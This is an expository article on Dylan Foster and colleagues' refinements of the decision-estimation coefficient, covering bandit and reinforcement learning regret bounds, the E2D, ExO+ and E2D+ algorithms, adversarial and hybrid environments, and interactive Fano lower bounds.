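# Dylan Foster's refinements of the decision-estimation coefficient

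## What the decision-estimation coefficient measures and what its first version left open

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is a quantity in mathematical learning theory. For a given class of possible environments, it measures how much reward a learner must give up while finding out by trial and error which decisions are good. The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") whose average rewards it does not know. Reinforcement learning is harder and more general, because each action also changes the state of the environment and, with it, the later options.

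Theorists have had complexity measures for learning from a fixed set of examples for decades. The best known, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, gives both a number of examples that is enough for learning and a minimum that every method needs. A similar measure was harder to find for learning by trial and error, because the learner's own choices determine what data it sees, and a poor choice loses reward and may teach nothing. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proposed the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) as such a measure. They proved a lower bound on the losses of every algorithm in terms of the DEC, and they gave a general algorithm whose losses come close to that bound. A gap remained between the lower bound and the algorithm's guarantee, and much of the later work on the DEC has gone into closing it.

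Dylan J. Foster did a PhD at Cornell and a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. According to his Microsoft Research profile, *Dylan Foster*, he is a principal researcher in the New York City laboratory and works out of the New England office. The first DEC paper dates from December 2021, according to the dblp bibliography *Dylan J. Foster*. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, June 2022) extended the coefficient to environments that an adversary changes every round. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, January 2023) introduced a constrained version that closed all but one of the gaps. In April 2023, Andrew Wagenmaker and Foster published a paper on instance-optimality, which concerns guarantees fitted to the particular environment rather than the worst one in the class.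 Foster and Alexander Rakhlin then gathered the theory into a monograph, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (December 2023). *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, October 2024) put the lower bounds of classical statistics and those of interactive learning into one framework.

### The protocol

All of this work shares a setting that the 2021 paper named "Decision Making with Structured Observations". The learner starts with a set of available decisions and a model class ℳ. A model M gives, for every decision π, a probability distribution M(π) over what may happen next. One model, M⋆, describes the real environment, and the learner does not know which one it is. There are T rounds, and each has two steps:

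1. The learner chooses a decision π, usually by drawing it at random from a distribution p of its own design.
2. Nature draws a reward and an observation from M⋆(π), independently of earlier rounds, and the learner sees both.

The theory assumes that M⋆ belongs to ℳ, a condition known as realizability. This assumption is standard but substantial. The learner does not need to know which model is true, but the true model must be among its candidates.

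In a bandit problem with ten slot machines, a decision is which machine to play, and the reward is the payout, which is all the learner observes. If ℳ contains every possible list of ten payoff distributions, the learner learns nothing about the other nine arms by pulling one. A smaller class builds in structure. In a linear bandit, for example, the average reward is a linear function of an arm's known features, so the learner can use each pull to learn about arms it has never tried.

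Episodic reinforcement learning fits the same framework if each round is a whole episode. The environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and an episode lasts H steps. The decision is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state at every step. The reward is the total over the episode, and the observation is the trajectory, which consists of the states, actions and rewards at each step. With finitely many states and actions, observing the trajectory rather than only the total reward reduces the number of episodes a learner needs from exponential to polynomial in H.

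To measure performance, let g(M, π) be the shortfall of a decision: the average reward of the best decision under M, minus the average reward of π under M. Regret adds up the shortfalls of everything the learner did:

Regret = E[g(M⋆, π₁)] + E[g(M⋆, π₂)] + … + E[g(M⋆, π_T)]

Here each expectation is over the learner's random choice in that round. PAC risk (for "probably approximately correct") counts only one final decision π̂, which the learner picks after T rounds of exploration:

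PAC risk = E[g(M⋆, π̂)]

The 2021 bounds concern the first criterion, which counts all the reward a learner loses while exploring, whereas the second does not count these losses.

One more definition is necessary, a measure of how easily data tell two models apart. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions P and Q with densities p and q is

D²(P, Q) = ∫ (√p − √q)²

Squared Hellinger distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 2 when they never produce the same outcome. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are about 0.01 apart. Foster and colleagues gave a bandit example in 2021 where comparing average rewards is not enough. Only the best arm has its own index encoded in the far decimal places of its payout. A single pull of that arm reveals the index, so a learner can find the best arm by trying each arm once. Hellinger distance captures this information,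 but a comparison of averages misses it because the encoding barely changes them.

### The coefficient as a game

The original form of the coefficient, now known as the offset DEC, depends on the class ℳ, on a reference model M̄ and on a number γ > 0. The reference model is best thought of as the learner's current guess at the truth. The definition is

decᵧ(ℳ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ g(M, π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ], with π drawn from p.

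The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a two-player game. The learner first commits to a distribution p over decisions. Nature then sees p and picks the model that maximizes regret minus γ times information, where "information" means how clearly the outcomes of the learner's decisions would distinguish that model from the guess, M̄. If the outcomes would look very different from what M̄ predicts, the learner would soon discover its mistake, so the penalty term counts against such a model. The worst case is a model under which p has high regret but the outcomes look just as M̄ predicts.

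For example, suppose there are ten arms that each pay either 1 or 0. The reference model gives every arm a payoff probability of 0.5, γ is 1,000, and nature raises one arm's probability to 0.5 + Δ. The learner has no reason to prefer any arm, so it plays each with probability 0.1, and its regret per round is 0.9Δ. The information is about 0.1 × Δ², since only one pull in ten touches the arm that differs, so the score is roughly 0.9Δ − 100Δ². At Δ = 0.1 the score is −0.91, because a gap that large causes high regret but the learner would detect it quickly. Nature maximizes the score at about 0.002 by choosing a gap of about 0.0045.

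The paper shows that the coefficient is of order A/γ for A arms with arbitrary payoff distributions. The coefficient would be of order 1/γ, regardless of the number of arms, if the learner could see every arm's payoff after each round. The numerator is therefore a kind of dimension that shrinks as decisions become more informative about one another.

### From estimates to decisions

The same game also yields an algorithm, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* treats this double role as the central point of the theory. Learning by trial and error can use many different algorithms, whereas prediction from fixed data has, to a first approximation, only one, which is to fit the data. A theory of how hard a trial-and-error problem is therefore has to address how to solve it.

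Estimation-to-Decisions, or E2D, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the true model from all the data so far.
2. Solve the game with that estimate as the reference model.
3. Draw a decision from the distribution p that solves it.
4. Observe the outcome and pass it to the estimator.

A learner that took the best decision under its estimate would explore too little, and solving the game corrects for this. In the ten-armed case, a simple formula is good enough. The learner plays each arm with probability 1/(λ + 2γ × gap), where the gap is the arm's estimated distance from the best arm and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 1,000 and nine arms that each look worse by 0.1, the leading arm gets about 95.5% of the plays and each of the others about 0.5%.

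The proof that E2D works takes only a few lines. Let Est(T) be the estimation error, the sum over all rounds of the expected squared Hellinger distance between the true model and the estimate at the decision played. In each round, subtract γ times that round's error from the regret and add it back separately. What is left after the subtraction is the score of the game when nature's move is M⋆. By realizability M⋆ is one of the moves open to nature, so the score cannot exceed the value of the game. Summing over rounds gives

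Regret ≤ T · (largest DEC over the estimates) + γ · Est(T)

The argument works with any estimator. For a finite class ℳ, a method by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk weights each model by how well it has predicted the data and outputs the weighted mixture. Its expected estimation error is at most log|ℳ|, no matter how long the learner plays. The mixture belongs to the convex hull co(ℳ), the set of all probability mixtures of models in ℳ, but not necessarily to ℳ.

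### The bounds of 2021

The lower bound starts from the same game. If we run any algorithm in an environment where the reference model M̄ is true and average the distributions it plays, then by the definition of the DEC, some other model M in the class gives this average a large shortfall relative to the information it collects. If that information is limited, the algorithm can hardly tell M from M̄, so it behaves similarly under both and has a large shortfall under M.

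Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the two results are:

- **Upper bound:** regret is at most of order min over γ of max{ decᵧ(ℳ, M̄) · T, γ · log|ℳ| }, for the worst reference model M̄ in co(ℳ).
- **Lower bound:** regret is at least of order max over γ of min{ decᵧ(ℳ′, M̄) · T, γ }, for the worst reference model M̄ in ℳ, where ℳ′ is a restricted part of the class near M̄.

The order of min and max makes little difference, since one can swap them under mild conditions. In both expressions, the first term falls as γ grows and the second rises, so the bound is the value at which they are equal.

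For a class with 10 arms, T = 1,000,000, log|ℳ| = 10 and a DEC of 10/γ, the two terms in the upper bound are 10,000,000/γ and 10γ. They balance at γ = 1,000, which gives regret of about 10,000. In the lower bound, the second term is γ, so the terms balance at γ ≈ 3,162 and the regret is about 3,162. The ratio between the two bounds is √10, the square root of log|ℳ|. These figures show only how the bounds scale. The high-probability version of the lower bound divides by a constant of more than 190,000, which at this T would leave a guaranteed regret of less than one unit of reward.

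Together, the upper and lower bounds determine which convex classes with moderate estimation complexity are learnable. Foster and colleagues showed that, for these classes, some algorithm achieves regret of order T^p for a power p below one exactly when the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The lower bound also gives the right rate, up to factors of episode length and logarithms, for seven of the nine standard bandit and reinforcement learning problems in the 2021 paper. In general, however, the upper and lower bounds differ in three ways.

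The lower bound is localized, meaning that nature can choose models from only part of the class. The proof infers the algorithm's behaviour under M from its behaviour under M̄, and this step works only if the best achievable reward under M exceeds that under M̄ by at most a small amount, of order γ/T (about 0.003 in the example above). Even then, the bound holds only with some small probability. The proof for expected regret needs a stricter condition, that every decision have nearly the same shortfall under both models. Some restriction is unavoidable with the offset DEC, because for some classes the unrestricted coefficient exceeds the regret that a good algorithm attains. In the familiar bandit problem, the restriction does not weaken the bound, because the hardest alternatives differ only slightly from the reference. But the stricter condition can exclude the models that make a class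 hard, and Foster and colleagues observed in 2023 that the resulting bound can be arbitrarily loose.

**Reference models.** The lower bound allows only reference models inside ℳ. The upper bound must also allow improper ones, which lie outside ℳ, because the estimator outputs mixtures. For at least one class, the two choices give bounds that are arbitrarily far apart.

The factor log|ℳ|, which comes from estimation, multiplies γ in the upper bound but does not appear in the lower bound. It accounts for the entire difference between 10,000 and 3,162 in the example. The 2021 paper could already reduce this factor in some cases, using a second upper bound that replaces log|ℳ| with the logarithm of the number of decisions. For ten arms that logarithm is about 2.3, which lowers the upper bound from 10,000 to roughly 4,800. However, the second bound allows nature to choose any mixture of models,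 and its original proof showed that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one.

It is also unclear in general which bound should be tightened. For bandits with A arms, the best possible regret is of order √(AT), which matches the lower bound, so the estimation term only loosens the upper bound. For linear bandits on the unit ball in d dimensions, the best possible regret is of order d√T. The second upper bound attains this up to logarithms, but the lower bound is only √(dT), which is too small by a factor of √d. No single correction to the estimation term can fix both cases, and Foster and colleagues concluded that a full answer would need another complexity measure besides the DEC.

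## Regret when an adversary changes the environment each round

The 2021 theory assumes that one model, M⋆, generates the data in every round. Foster and colleagues dropped this assumption in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*. There, an adversary picks a model M_t from the class ℳ in each round and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far. This means the payoff distributions in a bandit problem can change between pulls, and the rewards and state transitions in reinforcement learning can change between episodes.

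Without a single true model, regret needs a new definition. If f(M, π) is the average reward of decision π under model M, then

Regret = max over π⋆ of the sum over t of E[ f(M_t, π⋆) − f(M_t, π_t) ]

The benchmark is the single decision that would have earned the most if used in all T rounds. A learner that follows the changes well can beat every fixed decision, so regret can be negative, which is impossible when the environment doesn't change.

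### Why mixtures matter

Estimation-to-Decisions fails at its first step because its estimation error stays small only if the data from every round come from the same model. An adversary can choose a new model each round. One trajectory gives very little information about the transitions of a whole Markov decision process (MDP), and those transitions may have changed by the next episode.

The adversary can also draw M_t independently in each round from a fixed probability distribution over the models in ℳ. The outcomes then have the same distribution as if the mixture of those models had generated them in every round. For example, take a class with two models of a slot machine, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. An adversary that flips a fair coin before each round to choose the model produces a machine that pays 1 half the time, although no such machine is in the class. The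 adversarial problem for ℳ is therefore at least as hard as the fixed-environment problem for the convex hull co(ℳ).

This is the reason for the convexified DEC, decᵧ(co(ℳ)), the offset DEC in which both the reference model and nature's model range over co(ℳ). In the main 2021 upper bound, only the reference model could be a mixture. Letting nature choose mixtures too can raise the value of the game but cannot lower it.

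The coin-flipping adversary never reacts to the learner. Foster and colleagues proved an upper bound, in terms of the same convexified DEC, that holds even against adversaries that do react. They regard this as the more surprising half of their result, and one would expect an adversary that reacts to cause more regret.

### The ExO+ algorithm

The upper bound requires an algorithm that never estimates a model. For bandits with finitely many arms, the standard one is EXP3, which keeps a running score for each arm. After each pull, it divides the reward by the probability of choosing that arm and adds the result to the arm's score. If that probability was 1%, it adds 100 times the reward, which makes the scores correct on average. EXP3 then picks arms with probabilities that grow exponentially in their scores. But it learns nothing about one arm from pulling another, so its regret grows with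 the number of arms even in a linear bandit, where a few numbers determine all the rewards.

Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a remedy in 2020, Exploration-by-Optimization, which Lattimore and András György extended in 2021. Instead of using a fixed formula for the reward estimates, the learner searches each round for the estimator that best exploits the structure of ℳ. ExO+ is a version of this method with high-probability guarantees. It repeats four steps:

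1. Compute exponential weights: q(π) is proportional to exp(η × the sum of past reward estimates for π), where η is a learning rate.
2. Solve a min-max problem for a sampling distribution p and an estimation function g. The number g(π′; π, z) is a score for decision π′ when the learner has played π and seen the outcome z.
3. Draw π_t from p and observe the outcome z_t, which consists of the reward and any further observation.
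4. Set the reward estimate of every decision π′ to g(π′; π_t, z_t) / p(π_t).

In step 2 the learner minimizes over p and g, and nature maximizes over models M in ℳ and comparison decisions π⋆. The objective is

E[ f(M, π⋆) − f(M, π) ] + (1/η) · E[ exp( (η/p(π)) · (g(π′; π, z) − g(π⋆; π, z)) ) − 1 ]

with π drawn from p, z from M(π) and π′ from q. The first term is the regret of the round. The second term grows when the estimates rank the decisions that q currently favours above π⋆. The exponential makes rare but very large errors expensive, and such errors are a real danger because step 4 divides by probabilities that may be tiny. EXP3 has no such protection, and its regret can be linear in T with constant probability.

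The proof resembles the one for Estimation-to-Decisions. Nature's maximum in step 2 runs over all of ℳ, so it covers whatever model the adversary picks in that round, and nothing depends on having identified an earlier one. Total regret is at most T times the value of the min-max problem, plus log|Π|/η for the exponential weights (|Π| is the number of decisions) and log(|Π|/δ)/η for a bound that holds for all comparison decisions at once with probability 1 − δ. The value of the min-max problem is at most the convexified DEC at γ = 1/(8η). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

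Regret ≤ decᵧ(co(ℳ)) · T + 16γ · log(|Π|/δ)

For ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the convexified DEC is at most 10/γ. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, choosing γ ≈ 300 gives the best guarantee, a regret of at most about 66,500.

The second term contains log|Π| rather than log|ℳ|, as in the second upper bound of 2021. A fixed environment is a special case of an adversarial one, so ExO+ also gives the explicit algorithm that the earlier bound lacked.

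The algorithm's running time and memory are linear in |Π|, which is practical for ten arms but not for most reinforcement learning. With 100 states and 2 actions, there are 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 69, so it remains useful even though the computation is infeasible. Foster and colleagues acknowledged this and left efficiency to later work.

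### The lower bound and its two limits

For the lower bound, Foster and colleagues combined the mixture argument with an improved proof for fixed environments. For every algorithm there is an adversary, which draws its models independently from some mixture, such that

E[Regret] + √E[(Regret)₊²] ≥ c · decᵧ(ℳ′, M̄) · T − O(√T)

for the worst reference model M̄ in co(ℳ) and the worst γ above a threshold of order √T, up to logarithms. Here c is a constant, (Regret)₊ is the regret with negative values replaced by zero, and ℳ′ is the part of co(ℳ) near M̄.

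Localization thus remains, with a margin of about γ/T, as in 2021. The other limit comes from the square root on the left. An algorithm might have no regret in 999 out of 1,000 runs and a regret of one million in the remaining run. Its expected regret would be 1,000, but the square-root term would be about 31,600, so a lower bound of 30,000 on the sum would not rule it out.

The lower bound is informative about algorithms for which large regret is rare enough. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm sub-Chebychev with parameter R if, for every t > 0, the probability of a regret of t or more is at most R²/t². If R = 10,000, for example, the probability of a regret of 100,000 or more is at most 1%. For every sub-Chebychev algorithm, R must be at least of the order of the right-hand side above, up to logarithms. ExO+ with δ = 1/T² is sub-Chebychev, and its R matches its regret bound up to logarithms.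 Apart from logarithms, any improvement on ExO+ by another sub-Chebychev algorithm is therefore limited to the gap due to localization and the factor log|Π|. For A arms, the upper bound is of order √(AT log A) and the lower bound is of order √(AT).

The tail condition is milder than in 2021, when the corresponding lower bound was informative only for algorithms with much thinner tails. For fixed environments, Foster, Golowich and Han removed the condition in 2023. In 2022, Lattimore proved a lower bound on expected regret with no tail condition and the right dependence on T, but it is loose by factors polynomial in the number of decisions.

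Neither limit affects whether learning is possible at all. The 2021 criterion still holds when the convexified DEC replaces the original. Regret of order T^p for some p below one is possible exactly when decᵧ(co(ℳ)) shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The theorem assumes that the number of decisions is finite, though it may grow with T as long as its logarithm grows no faster than T^q for some q below one. It also assumes that ℳ contains at least one model under which all decisions have the same average reward. The proof uses this model to scale down the differences between models until they meet the localization condition. This introduces a logarithmic factor, which does not change the exponent.

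### Two equivalent quantities

The convexified DEC is closely related to the Information Ratio, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced for learners with a prior belief about the environment. They squared the expected regret of a round and divided it by the information that the round provides about which decision is best. Foster and colleagues defined a parameterized version that subtracts the information instead:

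infᵧ(ℳ) = max over μ, min over p, of E[ f(M, π⋆) − f(M, π) ] − γ · E[ D²(posterior, prior) ]

Here μ is a joint prior over the model M and the best decision π⋆, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's beliefs about π⋆ after and before it sees the outcome. Nature moves first in this game, by choosing μ. The two quantities agree up to a constant in γ:

infᵧ(ℳ) ≤ decᵧ(co(ℳ)) ≤ inf at γ/4 of ℳ

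The proof uses the minimax theorem to swap the order of moves, then Bayes' rule to convert distances between outcome distributions into distances between beliefs about the best decision. By a similar argument, the value of the ExO+ min-max problem lies between the convexified DEC at γ = 1/(4η) and at γ = 1/(8η). For classes whose DEC is proportional to 1/γ, these bounds differ by a factor of two.

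The Information Ratio of ℳ always equals that of co(ℳ), because a prior over mixtures of models amounts to a prior over models. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio can reflect how much easier a fixed environment is than an adversarial one. The DEC does reflect this, so Foster and colleagues stated their results in terms of it.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In standard bandit problems, the adversary gains nothing by mixing, because the model class is already convex. With A arms, each model is a list of payoff distributions, and a mixture of such lists is another such list. Linear bandits are also convex because an average of linear functions is linear. The convexified DEC is at most A/γ for A arms and d/(4γ) for linear bandits in d dimensions, and ExO+ achieves regret of order √(AT log A) and √(dT log|Π|), respectively. Researchers had known for years that these problems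 remain tractable against an adversary, and convexity offers an explanation.

MDPs behave very differently. A mixture of MDPs is in general not an MDP, since the states that the learner has already passed through contain clues about which component is in force. The literature calls such a mixture a latent MDP. For the class of all MDPs with S states, A actions and horizon H, Foster and colleagues showed that the convexified DEC, even after localization, is at least

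A^min(S−1, H) / (24γ)

once γ is at least A^min(S−1, H)/6. In a fixed environment, the DEC of the same class is only polynomial in S, A and H, divided by γ.

Their construction adapts one by Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues (2021) and works like a combination lock. The adversary fixes a secret sequence of K = min(S−1, H) actions and draws one of K different MDPs at random each round. In one of them, the secret sequence leads along a chain of states to a slightly better chance of reward. The others respond to the secret actions in ways that cancel this effect on the states, so the learner sees the same distribution of states whatever it does and gets no hint that its first few actions were right. Only the complete sequence makes a difference, and it changes only the reward, in rounds when the adversary has drawn the MDP that rewards it.

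With 2 actions, 21 states and a horizon of 20, there are 2^20 possible action sequences, about one million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, balancing the terms of the lower bound gives a regret of about √(1,000,000 · T), which is no smaller than T until the learner has played about a million episodes. Each further step in the lock doubles that number. If the benchmark can also depend on the episode's history, the regret is higher still. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, a 2026 paper, cites a result from the same year that the best possible regret over T episodes is about √((SA)^H · T).

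### Fixed transitions with adversarial rewards

The lock requires an adversary that can change the transitions. Foster and colleagues suggested studying next the semi-adversarial problems in which reinforcement learning is still tractable. The most studied of these is a hybrid, in which the transitions are unknown but fixed and only the rewards change. Algorithms with polynomial regret already existed for special cases, such as MDPs with few states. ExO+ also applies to the hybrid, but its guarantee is tight only when the learner knows the transitions.

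Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025) gave a general answer in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*. They divide the set of all pairs of a model and a comparison policy into disjoint parts. The environment commits to one part at the start and may then switch freely among the models inside it. Using one part per model gives the fixed environment, and using one part per policy, each containing every model, gives the fully adversarial one. In the hybrid case, each part consists of one transition rule, one policy and all possible reward functions.

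Their algorithm keeps a belief ρ over the parts. Each round it solves a game like that of the DEC, in which the information term measures how far the outcome would move the learner's belief about the true part. It then plays, and replaces ρ with the posterior. The regret is at most

γ · log(number of parts) + T · decᵧ(class with mixtures only inside each part)

The DEC here uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance. Finer parts raise the first term and lower the second. In the hybrid case, mixing inside a part averages the reward functions but does not change the transitions. If the set of reward functions is convex, as it usually is, this adds no new models, and the DEC is that of the original class. The exponential growth disappears, leaving an estimation term of log(|Π||𝒫|), where 𝒫 is the set of possible transition rules. For low-rank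 MDPs, whose transitions factor through a small number of features, this improved the best known regret from T^(2/3) to √T.

Chen and Rakhlin independently developed a closely related extension in *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025). They also restrict the adversary to one of several sets of models and take mixtures only within each set. Their framework also covers corrupted data and privacy constraints. The upper bounds come from a generalized ExO+, and the lower bounds match them up to the logarithm of the number of sets. Chen and Rakhlin credit Dylan Foster with proposing such information sets in 2022, in the context of posterior sampling.

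log|𝒫| can be large because a transition rule describes the environment in full detail. Model-free methods avoid this term by estimating only value functions, which predict the future reward from each state and action. Liu and colleagues developed such a method for the hybrid, but it works only if the learner sees the entire reward function after each episode. Like the earlier optimistic DEC, their method relied on optimistic updates, which need an explicit estimate of the reward function. This estimate is hard to construct with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the rewards it received.

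In October 2025 the same three researchers, Liu, Wei and Zimmert, solved this problem for rewards that are linear in known features. Their paper, *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, replaces optimism with a second information term. Their coefficient, Dig-DEC (for "dual information gain"), subtracts two quantities from the regret. The first, as before, is the change in the learner's belief about the true part. The second measures how badly the value functions the learner currently believes in would fit the data from nature's model. The first term also keeps nature's choice close to the learner's current belief, so the learner no longer needs optimism or the reward estimate it required.

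The table compares regret rates for bilinear classes, a broad family of reinforcement learning problems in which the error of a candidate value function is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. In the on-policy case, the learner can detect a wrong candidate using only the policies it already plays, while in the off-policy case it must also play separate exploratory actions. Bellman completeness is the extra assumption that updating any candidate by one step of the true dynamics gives another candidate.

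| Method for the hybrid problem | Reward feedback | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Bandit | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Model-free, with optimism | Full reward function | T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) |
| Dig-DEC | Bandit | T^(5/6) | T^(13/15) |
| Dig-DEC with Bellman completeness | Bandit | T^(3/4) | T^(4/5) |

The model-free learner's regret bound avoids log|𝒫| but grows much faster with T. At a million episodes, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(5/6) is 100,000. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much larger the set of transition rules is than the set of value functions. It is unknown how much of the extra regret is unavoidable, and Liu and colleagues list the fundamental limits of model-free learning as an open question. If the reward features are unknown, the regret from estimating them can grow polynomially with the number of candidate feature maps, whereas an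 earlier algorithm for low-rank MDPs has only a logarithmic dependence on that number.

Dig-DEC also helps in fixed environments, where it never exceeds the optimistic DEC by more than 1/γ. Liu and colleagues constructed a three-armed bandit on which the optimistic method has regret of order √T and their method has regret of at most 1. This is because the optimistic method compares only average payoffs, while the belief term in Dig-DEC also captures other differences between payoff distributions.

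These general algorithms show what is statistically possible, but they are impractical because the learner must solve a min-max problem over all policies in every round. Efficient algorithms have been developed separately, for narrower settings. For linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the regret of efficient algorithms under adversarial rewards and bandit feedback fell from T^(14/15) in 2021 to T^(3/4) in 2024. In October 2026, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* presented an efficient algorithm with the optimal rate for this case.

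## Algorithms that match the lower bounds, and the remaining cost of estimation

In 2023 Foster, Golowich and Han returned to fixed environments with a new form of the game, the constrained DEC. The learner again picks a distribution p to keep its expected shortfall small, but nature may choose only models within Hellinger radius ε of the reference model, which means that the expected squared distance E[D²(M(π), M̄(π))] is at most ε². The value of this game gives a lower bound for every algorithm. An algorithm that uses the same quantity to choose its decisions has to keep the true model, M⋆, inside the radius. A poor estimate can leave M⋆ outside, and the solution of the game then guarantees nothing about the real environment. The original Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm did not face this problem because the offset DEC penalizes distant models without excluding them.

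Foster and colleagues call this "false exclusion". Choosing a better radius cannot prevent it, because an online estimator guarantees only that its total error over all rounds is small, so the estimate may be good in round 10 and poor in round 1,000. Their 2023 algorithm, E2D+, has one version for PAC risk and one for regret.

### Finding one good round

In the PAC version of the game, the learner chooses two distributions. The exploration distribution q determines which models lie within the radius, and the distribution p is for the final decision. E2D+ then works as follows:

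1. In each exploration round, estimate the model, solve the game with that estimate as the reference, play a decision drawn from q, and store p.
2. Pick a few of these rounds at random.
3. For each picked round, play its q many more times and fit a fresh estimate to the new data.
4. Find the round whose original estimate is closest to its fresh one, and draw the final decision from that round's p.

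E2D+ sets ε² to at least 32 times the average estimation error per round. By Markov's inequality, the squared distance between the estimate and M⋆ is then at most ε²/16 in at least half of the rounds. For a failure probability of 1%, E2D+ picks eight rounds, and the chance that none of the eight meets this bound is at most 1 in 256. The fresh estimates are reliable because each uses data from a single distribution, so an original estimate that agrees with its fresh one must also be close to M⋆. By the triangle inequality, M⋆ lies within the radius of the chosen estimate. Out of 9,000 rounds, exploration takes 1,000 and the eight tests take 1,000 each.

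With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

PAC risk ≤ constrained PAC DEC at radius 8 · √(log(2/δ) · Est / T)

where Est is the bound on the estimator's cumulative error. In noiseless problems the guarantee can be much stronger than the usual 1/√T rate. With A arms and noiseless rewards of 0 or 1, the constrained DEC drops to zero once the radius is below about 1/√A. The risk is then exactly zero with high probability after about A · log|ℳ| rounds, up to logarithms.

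### Limiting the loss in bad rounds

Regret accumulates over all rounds, so one good round is not enough to keep it low. E2D+ therefore divides the T rounds into epochs of doubling length, each with an exploration phase and a refinement phase. It also keeps a confidence set of models that are still plausible.

During exploration, the learner solves the game with its current estimate as the reference. The estimate must be a mixture of models from the confidence set. Nature may choose the estimate as its model, so the learner must choose a distribution that does well under it. The refinement phase tests a few of the exploration distributions, much as in the PAC version, but drops a candidate as soon as the mismatch becomes too large. The next confidence set contains the models that predict nearly the right outcomes for the selected distribution.

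Suppose the winning distribution earns 0.70 on average in the real environment, where the best decision earns 0.72. Every model in the new set predicts about 0.70 for this distribution, and so does every mixture of them. The best reward under the next estimate is therefore at least about 0.70, and the true best reward of 0.72 exceeds it by at most about 0.02.

This limits the loss even if M⋆ falls outside the radius in the next epoch. The learner's distribution still comes close to the best reward under the estimate, and the true optimum is only slightly higher. The remaining loss is the difference between the predicted and actual rewards of the learner's decisions. Over all rounds, these differences sum to at most about √(T · Est).

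With probability at least 1 − δ, E2D+ guarantees

Regret ≤ O(T log T) · (constrained DEC at radius ε̄) + O(√(T · log(1/δ) · Est))

where ε̄ is of order √(log(1/δ) · Est / T). The theorem assumes a regularity condition: for some constant C > 1, dividing the radius by C reduces the DEC by a factor of at most C². A DEC proportional to ε^ρ satisfies this for every ρ up to 2, and the familiar √T regret corresponds to ρ = 1. The condition is there because earlier epochs have larger radii. Going back one epoch halves the number of rounds and doubles the squared radius, which at most roughly doubles the DEC. No epoch therefore contributes much more than the last one, and the number of epochs accounts for the factor log T.

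### A class where the old guarantee is loose

Under a slightly stronger regularity condition, the new upper bound is never worse than the one from 2021, up to logarithms. Foster and colleagues also constructed a class on which it is much better. Leaving out constants, the class for T = 10⁸ has 10¹⁶ arms. Every arm pays exactly 0.5, except that one arm may pay 0.51 or 1. An additional decision pays nothing, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it reveals the index of the better arm. (If no arm is better, it reveals a random index.)

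The learner can't feasibly try 10¹⁶ arms one by one, so it has to play the revealing decision about 10,000 times, with regret of at most 1 each time. E2D+ guarantees regret of this order, √T, which is 10,000 here. The earlier bound guarantees only T^(5/8), or 100,000.

The difference comes from the localization margin. The tightest form of the earlier upper bound was also localized, but its margin grew with the DEC of the whole class. Here the models with an arm of reward 1 raise the margin to about 0.1, which is too wide to exclude the models with an arm of reward 0.51. The constrained DEC implicitly uses a margin of order γ/T, which at the same γ is about 0.001, small enough to exclude them.

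### When the estimation term is real

The upper and lower bounds now contain the same coefficient and differ mainly in its radius, which is √(Est(T)/T) in the upper bound and 1/√T in the lower bound. The gap also appears in the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret per round down to Δ. If the DEC lower bound requires T_DEC rounds, the true number lies between T_DEC and T_DEC · Est, up to logarithmic factors.

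For linear bandits in d dimensions, T_DEC is of order d/Δ² and Est is of order d, while the number of rounds needed is of order d²/Δ². With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 10,000 rounds and the upper bound is 1,000,000, and the upper bound has the right order. For 100 unrelated arms, the bounds are about the same, but the lower one has the right order and the estimation term is unnecessary, as it was in 2021.

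Chen and colleagues attribute the weak lower bound for linear bandits to the proof method. The DEC lower bound generalizes Le Cam's two-point method, which shows that an algorithm cannot tell two models apart. The d² bound for linear bandits usually comes from methods that use many hypotheses at once, such as Fano's. In its classical form, Fano's method takes m hypotheses, chosen so that no single answer is good for two of them. A guess made without data then succeeds with probability at most 1/m, and a learner needs about log m units of information to do much better. In d dimensions, m can be exponential in d, so log m can be proportional to d.

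This separation condition usually fails in interactive problems, where one decision may be fairly good under many models. The interactive Fano method of Chen and colleagues replaces it with an average. Draw a model M from a prior, and independently draw a complete run of the algorithm, with its data and final decision, from a reference distribution Q. They call this run "ghost data", because it has nothing to do with M. Let ρ be the probability that the final decision is nevertheless good for M, with a shortfall below Δ. If P_M is the distribution of real runs under M, the algorithm has a shortfall of at least Δ with probability at least δ whenever

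average over M of D(P_M, Q) < D(Bernoulli(1 − δ), Bernoulli(ρ))

for any δ below 1 − ρ. Here D can be any of a broad family of divergences, including Kullback–Leibler and squared Hellinger. The reasoning is that real runs resembling ghost runs cannot succeed much more often than ghost runs do. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ = 1/1,000, for example, an algorithm fails at least half the time if the left side is below 2.76. If ρ is one in a million, the threshold rises to 6.2.

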